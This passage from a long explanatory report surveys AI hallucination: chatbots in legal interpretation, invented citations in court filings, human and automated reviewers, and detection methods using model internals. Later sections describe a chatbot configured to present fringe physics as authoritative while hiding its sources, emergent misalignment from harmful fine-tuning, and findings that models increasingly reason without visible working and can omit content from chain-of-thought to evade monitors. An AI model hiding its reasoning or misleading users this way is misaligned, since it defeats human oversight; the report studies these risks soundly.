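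They suggest that a better use is to have a model argue both sides. They asked Ministral for the strongest argument that "physically restrained" requires tangible force. It gave six points, some quite good. One was that people contrast physical restraint with verbal or psychological restraint, which suggests that "physically" refers to force. Another quoted a definition of "restrain" from Merriam-Webster's dictionary, but the definition was invented, and a search for its exact words found nothing. So hallucination can affect questions about ordinary meaning too, here by supplying false evidence for a reasonable conclusion.

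In a new chat, Waldon and colleagues asked Ministral for the strongest argument against the same claim. Its response described both a child whose parents tell him to stay in his room and someone who feels unable to leave a crowded room as physically restrained. The researchers doubt that ordinary speakers would agree. But a judge who rejects these examples can still benefit from them, because rejecting them means working out what is missing.

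Waldon and colleagues found an ambiguity that neither of Ministral's arguments had identified. A committee chairman once "verbally restrained" a senator who was about to start a fight, using words to prevent it. A "verbally restrained" baseball player, by contrast, says little. The adverb can describe either how the restraint works or the kind of behaviour it limits, and Waldon and colleagues conclude that "physically restrained" has no single ordinary meaning without more context. If they are right, Newsom's question had no definite answer, although all thirty responses he received gave one.

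### A five-point checklist

For anyone who uses a model in legal interpretation, Waldon and colleagues recommend five practices:

1. **Use open models.** Companies change or withdraw closed ones, as the *Famiglio* test shows, and the other side in a case must be able to question the same model.
2. **Document the settings.** This includes the model's exact version, the full exchange, the temperature and the limits on the length of the input and output.
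3. **Use several models and several wordings.** A single answer may be an accident of phrasing.
4. **Verify specific claims independently.** Someone should look up every dictionary entry and, where possible, test claims about usage against real text or a survey.
5. **Recruit experts.** Courts could hire staff who understand linguistics and language models, and linguists can submit briefs.

Newsom already did part of this. He published his prompts, and in *Deleon* he used three chatbots and repeated the question in new chats. But he always worded the question the same way, so we can't tell from his thirty answers how much they depended on the wording.

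The first three requirements make a result easier to reproduce and challenge, but they do not make it true, since an open model with a fixed seed can give the same biased answer every time. The last two matter more for accuracy but are the most expensive, which weakens the argument that models offer courts a cheap alternative to surveys. Waldon and colleagues relax the first requirement for judges who only want arguments to consider. They compare this use to a discussion with a law clerk, whose ideas may help but whose opinion cannot justify a ruling.

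### Dictionaries and judges also vary

Supporters can fairly reply that critics hold models to a standard that nothing else meets. Judges have disagreed for years about what "physically restrained" means, without using chatbots. According to Waldon and colleagues, five federal appeals courts have held that pointing a gun is enough and three have held that it isn't. A robber's sentence may therefore depend on where he is tried, which is at least as arbitrary as having it depend on the wording of a prompt.

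Some evidence also favours the models. Eric Martínez compared GPT-4 with judges, lawyers and laypeople on questions about ordinary meaning from real cases. Purushothama and colleagues report that GPT-4 agreed with most laypeople on 78% of the questions, and on 83% of those where laypeople had a clear majority view. Martínez concludes that, under controlled conditions, models can track the public's view at least as well as courts do. Purushothama and colleagues reply that judges should hesitate to trust a tool that is wrong a fifth of the time and doesn't indicate when. Both can be right, because if courts are no better at judging what the public thinks, GPT-4 might be a useful second opinion even though it would be a poor authority.

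Another reply is that variation can be informative. Thomas Lee and Jesse Egbert put Newsom's trampoline question to ChatGPT 100 times. It answered yes 68 times, answered 18 times that the work could be landscaping but not in the traditional sense, and answered yes on certain conditions 14 times. Mixed answers like these can signal that a case is borderline, which a dictionary does not do. Arbel and Hoffman value models partly because they can show a range of meanings.

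But the 68% does not mean that 68 out of 100 people would say yes, because repeated answers from one model are, as Lee and Egbert point out, like repeated answers from one person. A user can also change the split by adjusting settings such as temperature, which have nothing to do with how people use English. A judge could reasonably treat mixed answers as a sign that the word's meaning is open to dispute and look for better evidence. Uniform answers are harder to interpret, because they may reflect a clear meaning or a shared habit, such as the preference for option A.

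The comparison with dictionary shopping also has limits. A judge can try any number of prompts and not mention those that gave answers the judge didn't want, whereas there are only so many dictionaries and the losing side can check the same one. Newsom's remedy of full disclosure would help, but only if judges also report the attempts they discarded.

### A dog in a hot car

Waldon and colleagues list courts in Colombia, India and Pakistan that have used chatbots to interpret law. In the United States, Judge Joshua Deahl followed Newsom's example in *Ross v. United States* (2025), a case before the District of Columbia's highest court.

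A trial court convicted Nina Ross of animal cruelty for leaving her dog in a car on a hot day. The appeals court overturned the conviction because the prosecution had not proved that leaving a dog in these conditions for over an hour would harm it. The court relied on an older case about a dog left out in the cold. Deahl dissented, arguing that everyone knows a hot car is dangerous for a dog, while the danger of cold weather is less obvious. He asked ChatGPT about both situations. It answered unequivocally that 80 minutes in a car at 98 °F (37 °C) with the windows slightly open is harmful. When he asked about a German shepherd left outside for five hours at 25 °F (−4 °C), the answer was essentially "it depends".

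As in *Snell* and *Deleon*, the answers did not affect the outcome. Deahl's questions also had little to do with the meaning of words. Whether heat harms dogs is a factual matter on which a vet could have testified. ChatGPT's answers do not settle whether everyone knows this, since a model trained on veterinary textbooks can output many facts that most dog owners don't know.

Deahl saw this problem and wrote that ChatGPT is "definitely not" a good proxy for common knowledge. In his view, if ChatGPT has a piece of information, that is slight evidence that the information is common knowledge, but if ChatGPT lacks it, that is much stronger evidence that it is not.

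## What human reviewers catch and miss

The case for oversight depends on reviewers catching what models get wrong. This is easiest to test in court filings, because a legal database can usually settle whether a cited case exists. Lawyers already have a duty to check, yet invented cases keep reaching judges.

### Invented cases

The first famous example was *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline in which the passenger's lawyers cited court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. In June 2023 a federal court in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty after finding that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, partly because they made misleading statements to the court.

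*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that a public tracker listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations by October 2026, 1,264 of them from that year. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, analyzed Damien Charlotin's database, which is probably the same tracker, when it had 2,184 entries. Of the 1,492 American entries, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

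Each entry in the *AI Hallucination Cases* database records an error that the filer missed and somebody else noticed. As Charlotin points out, the database does not cover all fake citations. Nobody knows how many fake citations went unnoticed, or how many AI-assisted filings were sound.

*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a 2024 study of chatbots' answers about federal court cases, which found hallucination rates from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. A later test of commercial legal research tools, some of which their makers advertised as free of hallucinations, found rates of 17% to 33%.

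In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave eight generations of ChatGPT the same 92 requests for legal documents and counted only citations that matched no real case or had the wrong case name. The share of these citations fell from around 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. If errors were independent, a brief with 20 citations from GPT-5.1 would have about a 74% chance of containing at least one bad citation. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, so a reviewer has more to check.

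### Checks that nobody made and checks that failed

In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina reprimanded Rudy Renfer, a government lawyer who had practised for 30 years. Derence Fivehouse had sued over a change to the medicines that a military health programme covers, and Renfer filed a brief opposing his request to add documents to the record. The brief cited real cases but attributed many quotations and rulings to them that they did not contain. It also cited page 296 of a decision that ends on page 295.

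Renfer was responsible for checking the brief. He testified that he had accidentally saved another document over his draft, panicked and used AI to catch up. He said he could have sworn he had edited the result, but he hadn't. His legal assistant filed the brief on his instructions. Fivehouse spotted the errors. Renfer first blamed an unfinished draft and admitted using AI only when the judge questioned him under oath. According to news reports the court cites, the Justice Department fired him the next day.

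The court also noted that Renfer's legal arguments were valid, so a supervisor who knew the law well and checked only the brief's conclusions might have approved it. The supervisor would have had to open the cited cases to find the errors.

More than one safeguard failed at the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. Wilbur (2026), in *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors*, describes an emergency motion from April 2026 that contained invented and misquoted authorities. The firm's mandatory training told lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything", and its manual required them to check all AI output independently. Its lawyers did not follow those rules, and the firm's ordinary citation check missed the errors, which opposing lawyers then found. Andrew Dietderich, the partner who signed the apology, took personal responsibility, and the firm sent the court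 dozens of corrections.

### Software that checks citations

Liu and colleagues also tested whether AI could do this checking. They took excerpts from real briefs written before 2022, planted errors in half of them, and added 300 statements by language models about what courts had decided. Five models then searched legal databases and the web for evidence of errors.

GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, more than any other model, but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged were wrong. Claude Opus 4.8, working in Anthropic's coding tool, was right about 76.1% of its flags but found only 62.8% of the errors. In ordinary briefs, where errors are rarer than in this test, a larger share of the flags would be false alarms.

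Most of the models found over 80% of the invented cases and mismatched names. Wrong page numbers were the hardest errors to find, largely because free databases often lack the official page numbers, and GPT-5 caught only 52.8% of them. It did better on misstated rulings, catching 83.2%, but it still missed roughly one in six of these errors, which are the most likely to affect a case.

The checkers also found more than ten citation errors that lawyers had made in the original briefs. Software like this could help a reviewer decide where to look first, but someone still has to sort the real errors from the false alarms.

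### Students and wrong physics answers

Detection studies can show how often people miss errors, which a list of court cases cannot. In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) asked 38 engineering students to judge four GPT-5.1 answers to multiple-choice physics questions. Two of the answers were wrong, and all four came with a short explanation.

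| GPT-5.1's answer | Students who judged it correctly |
|---|---|
| Mechanics, wrong | 94.7% |
| Electricity and magnetism, wrong | 89.5% |
| Mechanics, right | 89.5% |
| Electricity and magnetism, right | 68.4% |

Students who used AI more tended to judge fewer answers correctly (rank correlation −0.364, p = 0.025). Deutsch and Oca describe this as lower accuracy at detecting hallucinations, but the score also falls when students reject correct answers. Students made 22 mistakes, rejecting a correct answer in 16 cases and accepting a wrong one in six. Frequent users may have been too suspicious rather than too trusting, or students who struggle with physics may use AI more.

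The students did well at spotting wrong answers, but the conditions were favourable. They had studied the subject, each question had one right answer, and the survey asked them directly whether the solution was correct, which students copying out homework may never ask themselves.

The study also shows that asking the model again is a poor substitute for review, because the model can repeat the same wrong answer. On two mechanics questions in a separate set of trials, GPT-5.1 chose the same wrong answer 100 times out of 100.

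### Fringe physics in fluent prose

In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) looked at errors that only a specialist might recognise. They built two versions of ChatGPT from the standard GPT-5.1, one for questions about gravitational waves and one for the fine-structure constant, a number that sets the strength of electromagnetism. They gave each version ten papers from viXra, a website that hosts alternative theories, many of which mainstream physicists reject. They told both versions to treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work, and not to give references that would lead back to viXra. Choosing the papers took about ten hours per topic, and the set-up took a few more.

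Two physicists marked the answers out of ten. On the six questions about gravitational waves, ordinary ChatGPT scored between 6 and 10, and the altered version between 0 and 2. Most of the altered answers about the fine-structure constant scored 0.

Some of the bad answers began with a true statement. On the question of whether the LIGO observatory had detected gravitational waves, the altered version stated correctly that it had recorded genuine signals. It then described them as waves in a field or in the vacuum and denied that they were distortions of spacetime. A reader who confirmed only that LIGO had detected something might trust the false explanation as well.

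Collins and colleagues infer that lay readers could not tell the difference, but they tested none. They base this on the non-physicists on the team, who could not have done so without the physicists' help. This carries some weight, since one of them, Collins, has spent 45 years among gravitational-wave researchers. But a reader who looked up gravitational waves in an encyclopedia would quickly find that it contradicted the altered answers. The experiment shows how easily someone can make a chatbot fluent and wrong, and that fluency doesn't help readers tell the two versions apart. It doesn't show how many readers would be fooled, or that ordinary ChatGPT misleads people on these questions.

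### People, AI and both together

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, compared crowd workers with an AI checker on 1,918 sentences from replies by Google's model Gemini. Careful human raters had already marked the sentences as accurate or inaccurate. The crowd workers had no special training in fact-checking and used online research to judge the sentences. The AI checker searched the web, picked out quotations and reasoned about each claim.

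The AI checker judged each sentence 50 times, and its most common verdict counted as its answer. Its confidence was the share of usable attempts that gave that verdict. In the combined system, the AI's verdict stood if its confidence was above 62%, and people judged the other 280 sentences.

| Who decided | Correct |
|---|---|
| One person, on average | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
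| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people deciding the 280 least certain sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the AI's search results and quotations | 91.3% |

The workers improved the results only because the system sent them the sentences the AI was uncertain about. Their majority vote was right on 71.3% of those 280 sentences, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Where the AI was very confident, it was more accurate than the workers, so letting them overrule it everywhere would have made the results worse. This is evidence that a human check isn't always better than none, although specialists might have done better.

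The final gain, from 89.3% to 91.3%, is less certain. The workers who saw the AI's evidence could include people from earlier rounds, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

The researchers also varied what the workers saw. Workers who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict together over-relied on them. They reached 86% accuracy when the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than people without any help when it was wrong. Showing only search results and quotations raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right, and did not lower it where the AI was wrong.

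In a later round with more experienced workers, the quotations did not significantly improve accuracy. Seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made these workers less accurate overall.

The workers had read several warnings that the AI could be misleading, so warnings are evidently not enough. Most people may not even need them. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 960 Americans, found that awareness of hallucinations was already widespread.

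### What a reviewer needs

These studies suggest that, besides knowledge, time and authority, a reviewer needs access to the source and some independence from the model's wording.

How much knowledge a reviewer needs depends on the error. Anyone can see that a decision ending on page 295 has no page 296, but one of the teachers in China needed to know biology to notice that an analogy for building proteins left out the water.

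Without the source, even an expert can only judge whether a text is plausible. Reuters, in *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* (2026), describes how the state's Supreme Court fined Stephen Aarons $5,000 in September 2026 over his brief for a client serving a life sentence. Aarons had given ChatGPT a trial transcript and expected "a bulletproof summary". The resulting brief contained testimony from witnesses who did not exist. A reviewer could have exposed them by searching the transcript for their names, but not through legal knowledge alone.

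Checking sources can also be expensive. Liu and colleagues report that commercial legal databases may charge up to $100 per search, which puts people without a lawyer at a disadvantage. Free databases have gaps, and a careless checker can mistake a missing case for an invented one. Of 132 genuine citations missing from one free database, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% as hallucinations and GPT-5 flagged 25%. In Canada, a free national database makes it much easier to check whether a case exists.

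The effect of time is easiest to measure with an AI reviewer, because a researcher can fix how much it checks. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed AI-written drafts against company accounts. It caught none of the faulty drafts when it could not look anything up, 32% with one look-up, 48% with three and all of them with nine. It made about seven fewer look-ups per draft when it was told that the error rate was 3%, although the real rate was 30%. People may behave differently, but a lawyer who believes that a tool rarely makes mistakes has the same reason to stop checking early.

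Deadlines can leave no time for review. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports on a brief in Delaware that cited invented authorities. The local lawyer said he had received it at the last minute. The judge found that all three lawyers on the brief had broken professional rules, but fined only the other two. In medicine, clinicians in a simulation spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each AI-drafted note, according to *For the record*, a review of such tools. It adds that omissions may be especially hard to spot, because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there. The plasma-cell analogy contained an omission of this kind.

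Independence is the hardest of these conditions to arrange, because a reviewer normally starts by reading the model's text, as the psychiatrists who rated GPT-4's reports did. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on AI advice if they had to make their own decision before seeing it. A reviewer could do the same by reading the source and noting her own conclusion before opening the draft. This would use up some of the time the AI was supposed to save.

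### Checking an interpretation

A reviewer can usually finish checking a citation. An interpretation may leave her with a judgment that another competent reviewer would not share.

| Question | What answers it |
|---|---|
| Does the case exist? | A complete legal database |
| Does it contain the quoted words? | The text of the decision |
| Did the court rule what the brief claims? | A careful reading by someone who knows the law |
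| What does a disputed word in the law mean? | Arguments and evidence, over which experts may still differ |

A dispute over American research grants shows what can happen at the lower end of this table. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (May 2026), a federal court in New York ruled against the government for terminating more than 1,400 grants. Sidley's *When "The Devil Made Me Do It" Is Not a Defense* (2026) describes how officials had pasted grant descriptions into ChatGPT and asked whether each one related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), requesting a yes or no and an explanation in under 120 characters. One of the grants ChatGPT linked to DEI was for a study of whaling.

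Officials had not defined DEI for ChatGPT and did not know how it interpreted the term. The court found that they had not examined the grant applications, and it saw no evidence that they had meaningfully reviewed ChatGPT's explanations before adopting them. The explanations contained no invented case that a reviewer could have looked up.

It also noted that there was no example of an official who had read an explanation, disagreed and decided differently. Looking for such cases is a useful test of whether reviewers have the power to reject an output. The absence of any disagreement among more than a thousand disputable classifications suggests that nobody was reviewing them, whereas a low rejection rate could mean that the model is good.

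A law firm could measure how well its staff check citations by planting invented cases in drafts, as Liu and colleagues did with old briefs. An agency could plant obvious misclassifications, like the whaling study, among its grants. For borderline grants, it would first have to define what counts as related to DEI, because reviewers couldn't reject anything consistently without that definition.

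## What can be learned from inside a model

A reviewer of an AI-written analogy or report usually has only the text and perhaps its sources. Someone with access to the model can also examine the calculations that produced the text.

### Activations and directions

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers, often several thousand, called an activation. The next layer uses these activations to calculate new ones. Unlike the model's weights, its activations change with every text.

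A list of numbers also describes a point in a space with as many dimensions as there are numbers. A direction in this space is a fixed pattern of changes to the list. Suppose activations had only two numbers, which averaged (3, 1) for metaphorical sentences and (1, 2) for literal ones. The direction from literal to metaphorical would be (3, 1) − (1, 2) = (2, −1), so moving along it means raising the first number and lowering the second.

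A direction in a model's activations can separate two kinds of sentence perfectly and still have no effect on what the model writes. To test for an effect, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes. In activation patching, they run the model on one text and save an activation, then run it on a second text and insert the saved activation at the same point. If the second output becomes more like the first, the activation helps to cause the first output. In steering, they multiply a direction by a chosen strength and add it to an activation.

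### A direction for metaphor

In *The Geometry of Metaphor*, Li, Andersen and Lewis (2026) applied both techniques to seven open models. They gave the models short sentences such as "The skin is dry" and "The wit is dry" and asked whether each was literal or metaphoric.

Patching had the most effect in three places. Two were predictable: the word that differed between the sentences, and the colon after which the model writes its answer. The third was the end of the sentence, including the full stop. The full stop is the same in both sentences, so a difference in its activation has to come from the words before it. The researchers averaged the activations at the full stop for each kind of sentence and used the difference to steer:

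steered activation = original activation + strength × (metaphorical average − literal average)

The researchers also tried learning 16 or 32 directions and replacing only the part of the activation that lies along them. When a model had labelled a sentence wrongly, steering with the averages produced the right label in 54% to 88% of cases, depending on the model, and steering with the learned directions did so in 45% to 91%. This is good evidence of a causal effect, but steering this way can't be used to correct mistakes, because the researchers had to know the right label to decide which way to steer.

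Steering also changed what the models wrote. Llama 3.1 8B first explained the word "icy" in a description of a pavement as "extremely cold and slippery". When steered towards metaphor, it wrote "extremely cold and unfriendly". At the strength that worked best overall, steering with the averages turned 26% to 52% of literal explanations into metaphorical ones, but only 3% to 28% of metaphorical explanations into literal ones. Another model judged these outputs, and a human agreed with it on 79 of the 100 checked.

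The new explanation of the pavement is more figurative but wrong. The direction tracks whether a reading is metaphorical, and a metaphorical reading can be good or bad. "The atom is a solar system" is a metaphor whether a pupil learns from it that most of the atom's mass is at the centre, which is true, or that electrons follow orbits, which is false.

One task came closer to checking meaning by having the models judge whether a paraphrase was apt, such as "The puzzle is difficult" for "The puzzle is rocket science". Li and colleagues also found a direction for aptness, and steering along it shifted the models' answers. But an apt paraphrase captures only what the speaker meant. If the puzzle is easy, the paraphrase is still apt but the metaphor is misleading, and only someone who has tried the puzzle would know.

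The experiments covered short English sentences with a single metaphorical word. When an analogy runs through a whole paragraph, there may be no single full stop where researchers can look for it.

### Answering or abstaining

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied why models answer questions they have no way to answer. They tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion weights on three sets of questions. The unanswerable questions had no definitive answer, came with a passage that did not contain the answer, or required a document that had been removed.

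The researchers compared two of the scores from which a model calculates the probabilities for the first token of its reply:

margin = best score for a token that starts an answer − best score for a token that starts an abstention

A positive margin means that the model will probably answer, and its sign matched the full reply in 97.6% of cases. Margins were generally lower for unanswerable questions, so the activations contained some information about which questions were unanswerable. Even so, the margin was positive for 27% of them. One would expect this if training rewards guessing, but the study did not examine how the models were trained.

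The margin is roughly a sum of contributions from the model's parts. Some parts, called attention heads, move information between tokens, and others process each token separately. To find the parts that matter, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each one. They trained the gates, but not the model, to raise the margin for answerable questions and lower it for unanswerable ones. They then pushed all the gates towards open and, in a separate run, towards closed. The parts whose gates did not move with the push make up the commit-abstain circuit, which contains between 2.0% and 11.8% of each model's parts, with a median of 5.2%. The parts that push towards answering tend to come in earlier layers, and those that push towards abstaining come later and are often too weak to reverse the result.

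The researchers then amplified each group up to threefold. They also trained a small separate network to determine from the circuit's contributions whether the model should answer.

| Change | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Answering parts amplified | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Abstaining parts amplified | 19.7% | 41.5% |
| Decision by the small network | about 24.5% | 12.7% |

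Amplification merely exchanges one kind of mistake for the other. The small network did better, raising the share of right decisions from 69.2% to 81.4%, but it still answered 24.5% of the unanswerable questions. The paper does not highlight that figure, which follows from its other averages if the test contained equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, as the figures suggest. Unsupported answers fell by only about five percentage points, so most of the improvement came from fewer needless refusals.

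The circuit seems to contain something specific, because a network given the same number of randomly chosen parts did no better than the margin alone. But HaMI, an earlier detector that uses whole activations, averaged 79.2%, so a developer might not need to find the circuit. The labels for the two groups are also too simple. Removing the abstaining parts made the models answer more often, as expected, but so did removing the answering parts.

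Nguyen and colleagues studied only unanswerable questions, not wrong answers to answerable ones. Their method might therefore help when a user asks why a friend has gone quiet and the user's message doesn't contain the reason. It would help much less with the claim that electrons orbit the nucleus, because how electrons behave is an answerable question that the model got wrong.

### Poems and harmful advice

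Metaphors may also affect what a model learns from other text. If developers fine-tune a model on bad content in one field, such as insecure code, it may start giving harmful replies in unrelated fields, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Metaphors are a Source of Cross-Domain Misalignment of Large Reasoning Models*, Hu, Shu and colleagues (2026) suspected that metaphors help this misalignment spread because they connect one field with another. "Bypass", for example, can describe a road, a surgical operation or a way round a security system.

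In their first experiment, they trained two models on 42,700 poems and then fine-tuned them on harmful advice, medical for Qwen3-32B and legal for a smaller DeepSeek model. For comparison, they fine-tuned copies that had not been trained on the poems. They then asked the models about other subjects, and a grader rated the answers for harm. On legal questions, 23.8% of Qwen's answers were rated seriously harmful without the poems and 60.4% with them.

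Poems differ from other text in more than their metaphors. Without poems in its training, 7.0% of the DeepSeek model's answers about security were harmful. Training on the full poems raised this to 16.4%, and training on the poems with their metaphors masked raised it to 12.9%, so more than half of the increase remained without the metaphors. The experiment also didn't test the same amount of ordinary prose, which might have had a similar effect.

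The second experiment was better controlled. The researchers masked 49,772 metaphors in the harmful medical advice itself and compared this with masking the same number of random tokens.

| Model and questions | Random tokens masked | Metaphors masked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, security | 47.1% | 28.8% |
| Qwen, legal | 28.0% | 19.3% |
| DeepSeek, security | 37.0% | 35.2% |
| DeepSeek, legal | 47.0% | 44.2% |

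The effect is large for Qwen on security and small for DeepSeek. Some of it may come from an imperfect control. Random masks probably often fall on words such as "the", so masking metaphors may remove more of the harmful advice than random masking does. Qwen3-32B also graded the answers. Its ratings were within one level of a human's at least 90% of the time, but the top two of the five levels count as harmful, so a one-level difference can change whether an answer is counted as harmful.

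Metaphors also seemed to help repair a harmful model. The researchers retrained one on ten good examples with some of the tokens masked. Afterwards, 24.5% of its answers were critically harmful when the masked tokens were metaphors, compared with 16.5% when they were chosen at random. So the study doesn't support removing all figurative language from training text.

Hu and colleagues then built a detector using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features, only a few of which are active at once. People can often describe what a feature responds to, and one was labelled "Evasion of detection or controls". The detector uses the features most closely linked to harmful behaviour to predict whether a reply will be harmful before the model writes it. After training on 100 questions, it was right on 75% of another 100 with ten features and on 80% with fifty.

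Half of the replies in this test were harmful. In practice a smaller share would be, so more of the warnings would be false alarms, as with the citation checkers. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 replies are harmful and that the detector classifies 80% of each kind correctly. It would flag 80 harmful replies and 1,980 harmless ones, so about 4% of its warnings would be correct. The detector also looks for harmful advice, not false mappings, so it would probably miss a well-meant but misleading analogy for a physics class.

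### Asking the same question ten times

Semantic entropy, an earlier method for detecting wrong and arbitrary answers, doesn't require access to a model's activations. It measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies over several attempts at the same question. Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, explain why meaning matters more than wording. A model that answers "The capital of France is Paris" and then "Paris is France's capital" has changed its wording but not its answer. A second model therefore groups together answers that imply each other.

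Suppose someone asks ten times where a little-known poet was born:

| Meaning | Examples of wording | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds | "She was born in Leeds", "Her birthplace was Leeds" | 5 | 0.5 |
| York | "York", "She came into the world in York" | 3 | 0.3 |
| Hull | "She was born in Hull", "Hull" | 2 | 0.2 |

semantic entropy = −sum of (share × log share) = 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03

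The score would be 0 if all ten answers meant Leeds and 2.30 if they named ten different towns. A high score suggests a guess. Tjandra and colleagues used such scores to train Llama 3 8B to answer "I don't know". Their method needed no answer key and reduced hallucinations in sentence-length answers by up to 30.1% compared with earlier training methods.

A method that scores variation among answers needs no answer key, but variation in metaphors and interpretations doesn't necessarily indicate error. Ten good analogies for electric current would get a high score although none of them is wrong, and ten readings of a friend's silence may differ because several are defensible. A worse problem is that a shared error goes undetected. If all ten answers describe electrons in orbits, the score is 0, although electrons don't orbit the nucleus.

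### Errors that give no warning

Such uniform errors are common. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested semantic entropy on seven sets of questions and counted how often all the answers to a question fell into one group even though the model was hallucinating. This happened for 39% of hallucinated answers to ambiguous questions and 99% of those in financial summaries. The basic score is 0 in all these cases.

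The figure for summaries may partly reflect how the researchers grouped the answers. They compared numerical representations of the texts rather than testing whether each text implied the other, so two summaries that differed in one crucial figure could easily count as the same. A version that measures degrees of similarity did much better with GPT-5.4, scoring a hallucinated summary higher than a sound one about 75% of the time. The basic method did so 49% of the time, no better than chance.

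Looking inside a model does not always reveal its errors. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) argues that "stubborn" errors, which a model repeats consistently, also defeat detectors that take a single fixed reading of activations. Such a detector cannot distinguish a confident error from a confident truth if the model's calculations look the same for both.

Warning signs can also disappear partway through an answer. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, followed several small Qwen models as they wrote long factual answers. The spread of probabilities over the next token widened when a model began a false claim, then narrowed by half within one token. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim, and these were almost four times as common as first errors.

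One explanation is that once a report includes the claim that a client fears intimacy, a sentence about how this fear affects her friendships follows naturally, so the model can give it a high probability. Chakrabarti did not test psychological reports or summaries, so for these the explanation is still a guess. If it is right, a reviewer should pay most attention to the first doubtful claim in a passage, because later claims that build on it may not trigger an alarm.

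A detector may also rely on a clue that works only under test conditions. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, examined detectors that flag objects mentioned in an AI-written caption but missing from the picture. Models tend to mention large, obvious objects first and make more mistakes later in the caption. A rule based only on how late a word appeared did almost as well as the best detector, with an average score of 80.5 compared with 81.3, on a scale where guessing scores 50.

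Some of the detectors were in effect using the same rule. With one captioning model, two of them worked nearly as well when the researchers replaced the picture with a blank grey image. When the researchers asked that model to describe the smallest objects first, both detectors fell almost to chance. A detector that performs well on short textbook analogies could fail in the same way on a long analogy in a lesson plan.

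### Reasoning that people can read

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text is far easier to read than activations. A biology teacher could check whether it mentioned the water molecule before the model compared building a protein to joining bricks.

This source of evidence is becoming less informative. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they expected.

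Newer models can do more without writing anything down. Without showing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a report on the findings by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when researchers tell them to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

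The trend will probably continue. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a study from OpenAI, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that models that predict text better after pretraining also reason better without written steps. They expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their visible reasoning.

These tests involved mathematics and computer tasks, not analogies or summaries. But most analogies take far less work than a 40-minute mathematics problem, so a model may well produce one without any written reasoning. The teacher learns something useful if the reasoning mentions the water molecule, but she can't conclude that the model overlooked the molecule if the reasoning leaves it out.

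### What a developer could certify

A developer could use today's tools to certify a narrow claim about a particular version of a model, such as how often the model answers unanswerable questions of a given kind and how often it declines answerable ones, with and without a detector. The developer would need a test set that resembles the intended use, reworded questions to expose detectors that depend on a shortcut, and enough cases. Even if a detector caught all 300 errors in a test, the developer could say with 95% confidence only that it misses fewer than about 1% of similar errors.

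Tools that look inside a model can also show what its judgements depend on. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026) traced how image-recognition models connect icons with abstract words and found that "angry" depends on concrete cues such as fire. It suggests using the method to check whether a model's cues match what people intend. A developer could use it to find out whether a model that grades pictures of "marriage" passes any picture that contains a heart.

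None of these methods could certify that a model's analogies are free of false mappings, that its summaries stay within the evidence or that its account of a client's motives is sound. No published detector appears to target these problems directly. To build and test one, researchers would need many examples that experts had already marked as misleading or sound. This is feasible for analogies, as the study of GPT-4o's physics and biology analogies showed on a small scale, but the experts would still have to agree, and they often disagree about interpretations.

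Methods that read activations also require a model's weights, which companies usually keep private for their leading models, so a school or a court can't use these methods on ChatGPT. Even the token probabilities that outsiders receive may be very limited. Pawar and colleagues requested five candidates for each token from GPT-5.4 and got only one. Schools and courts would have to rely on the developer's own tests or on an outside body with special access, such as AISI. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers don't understand their limits well.

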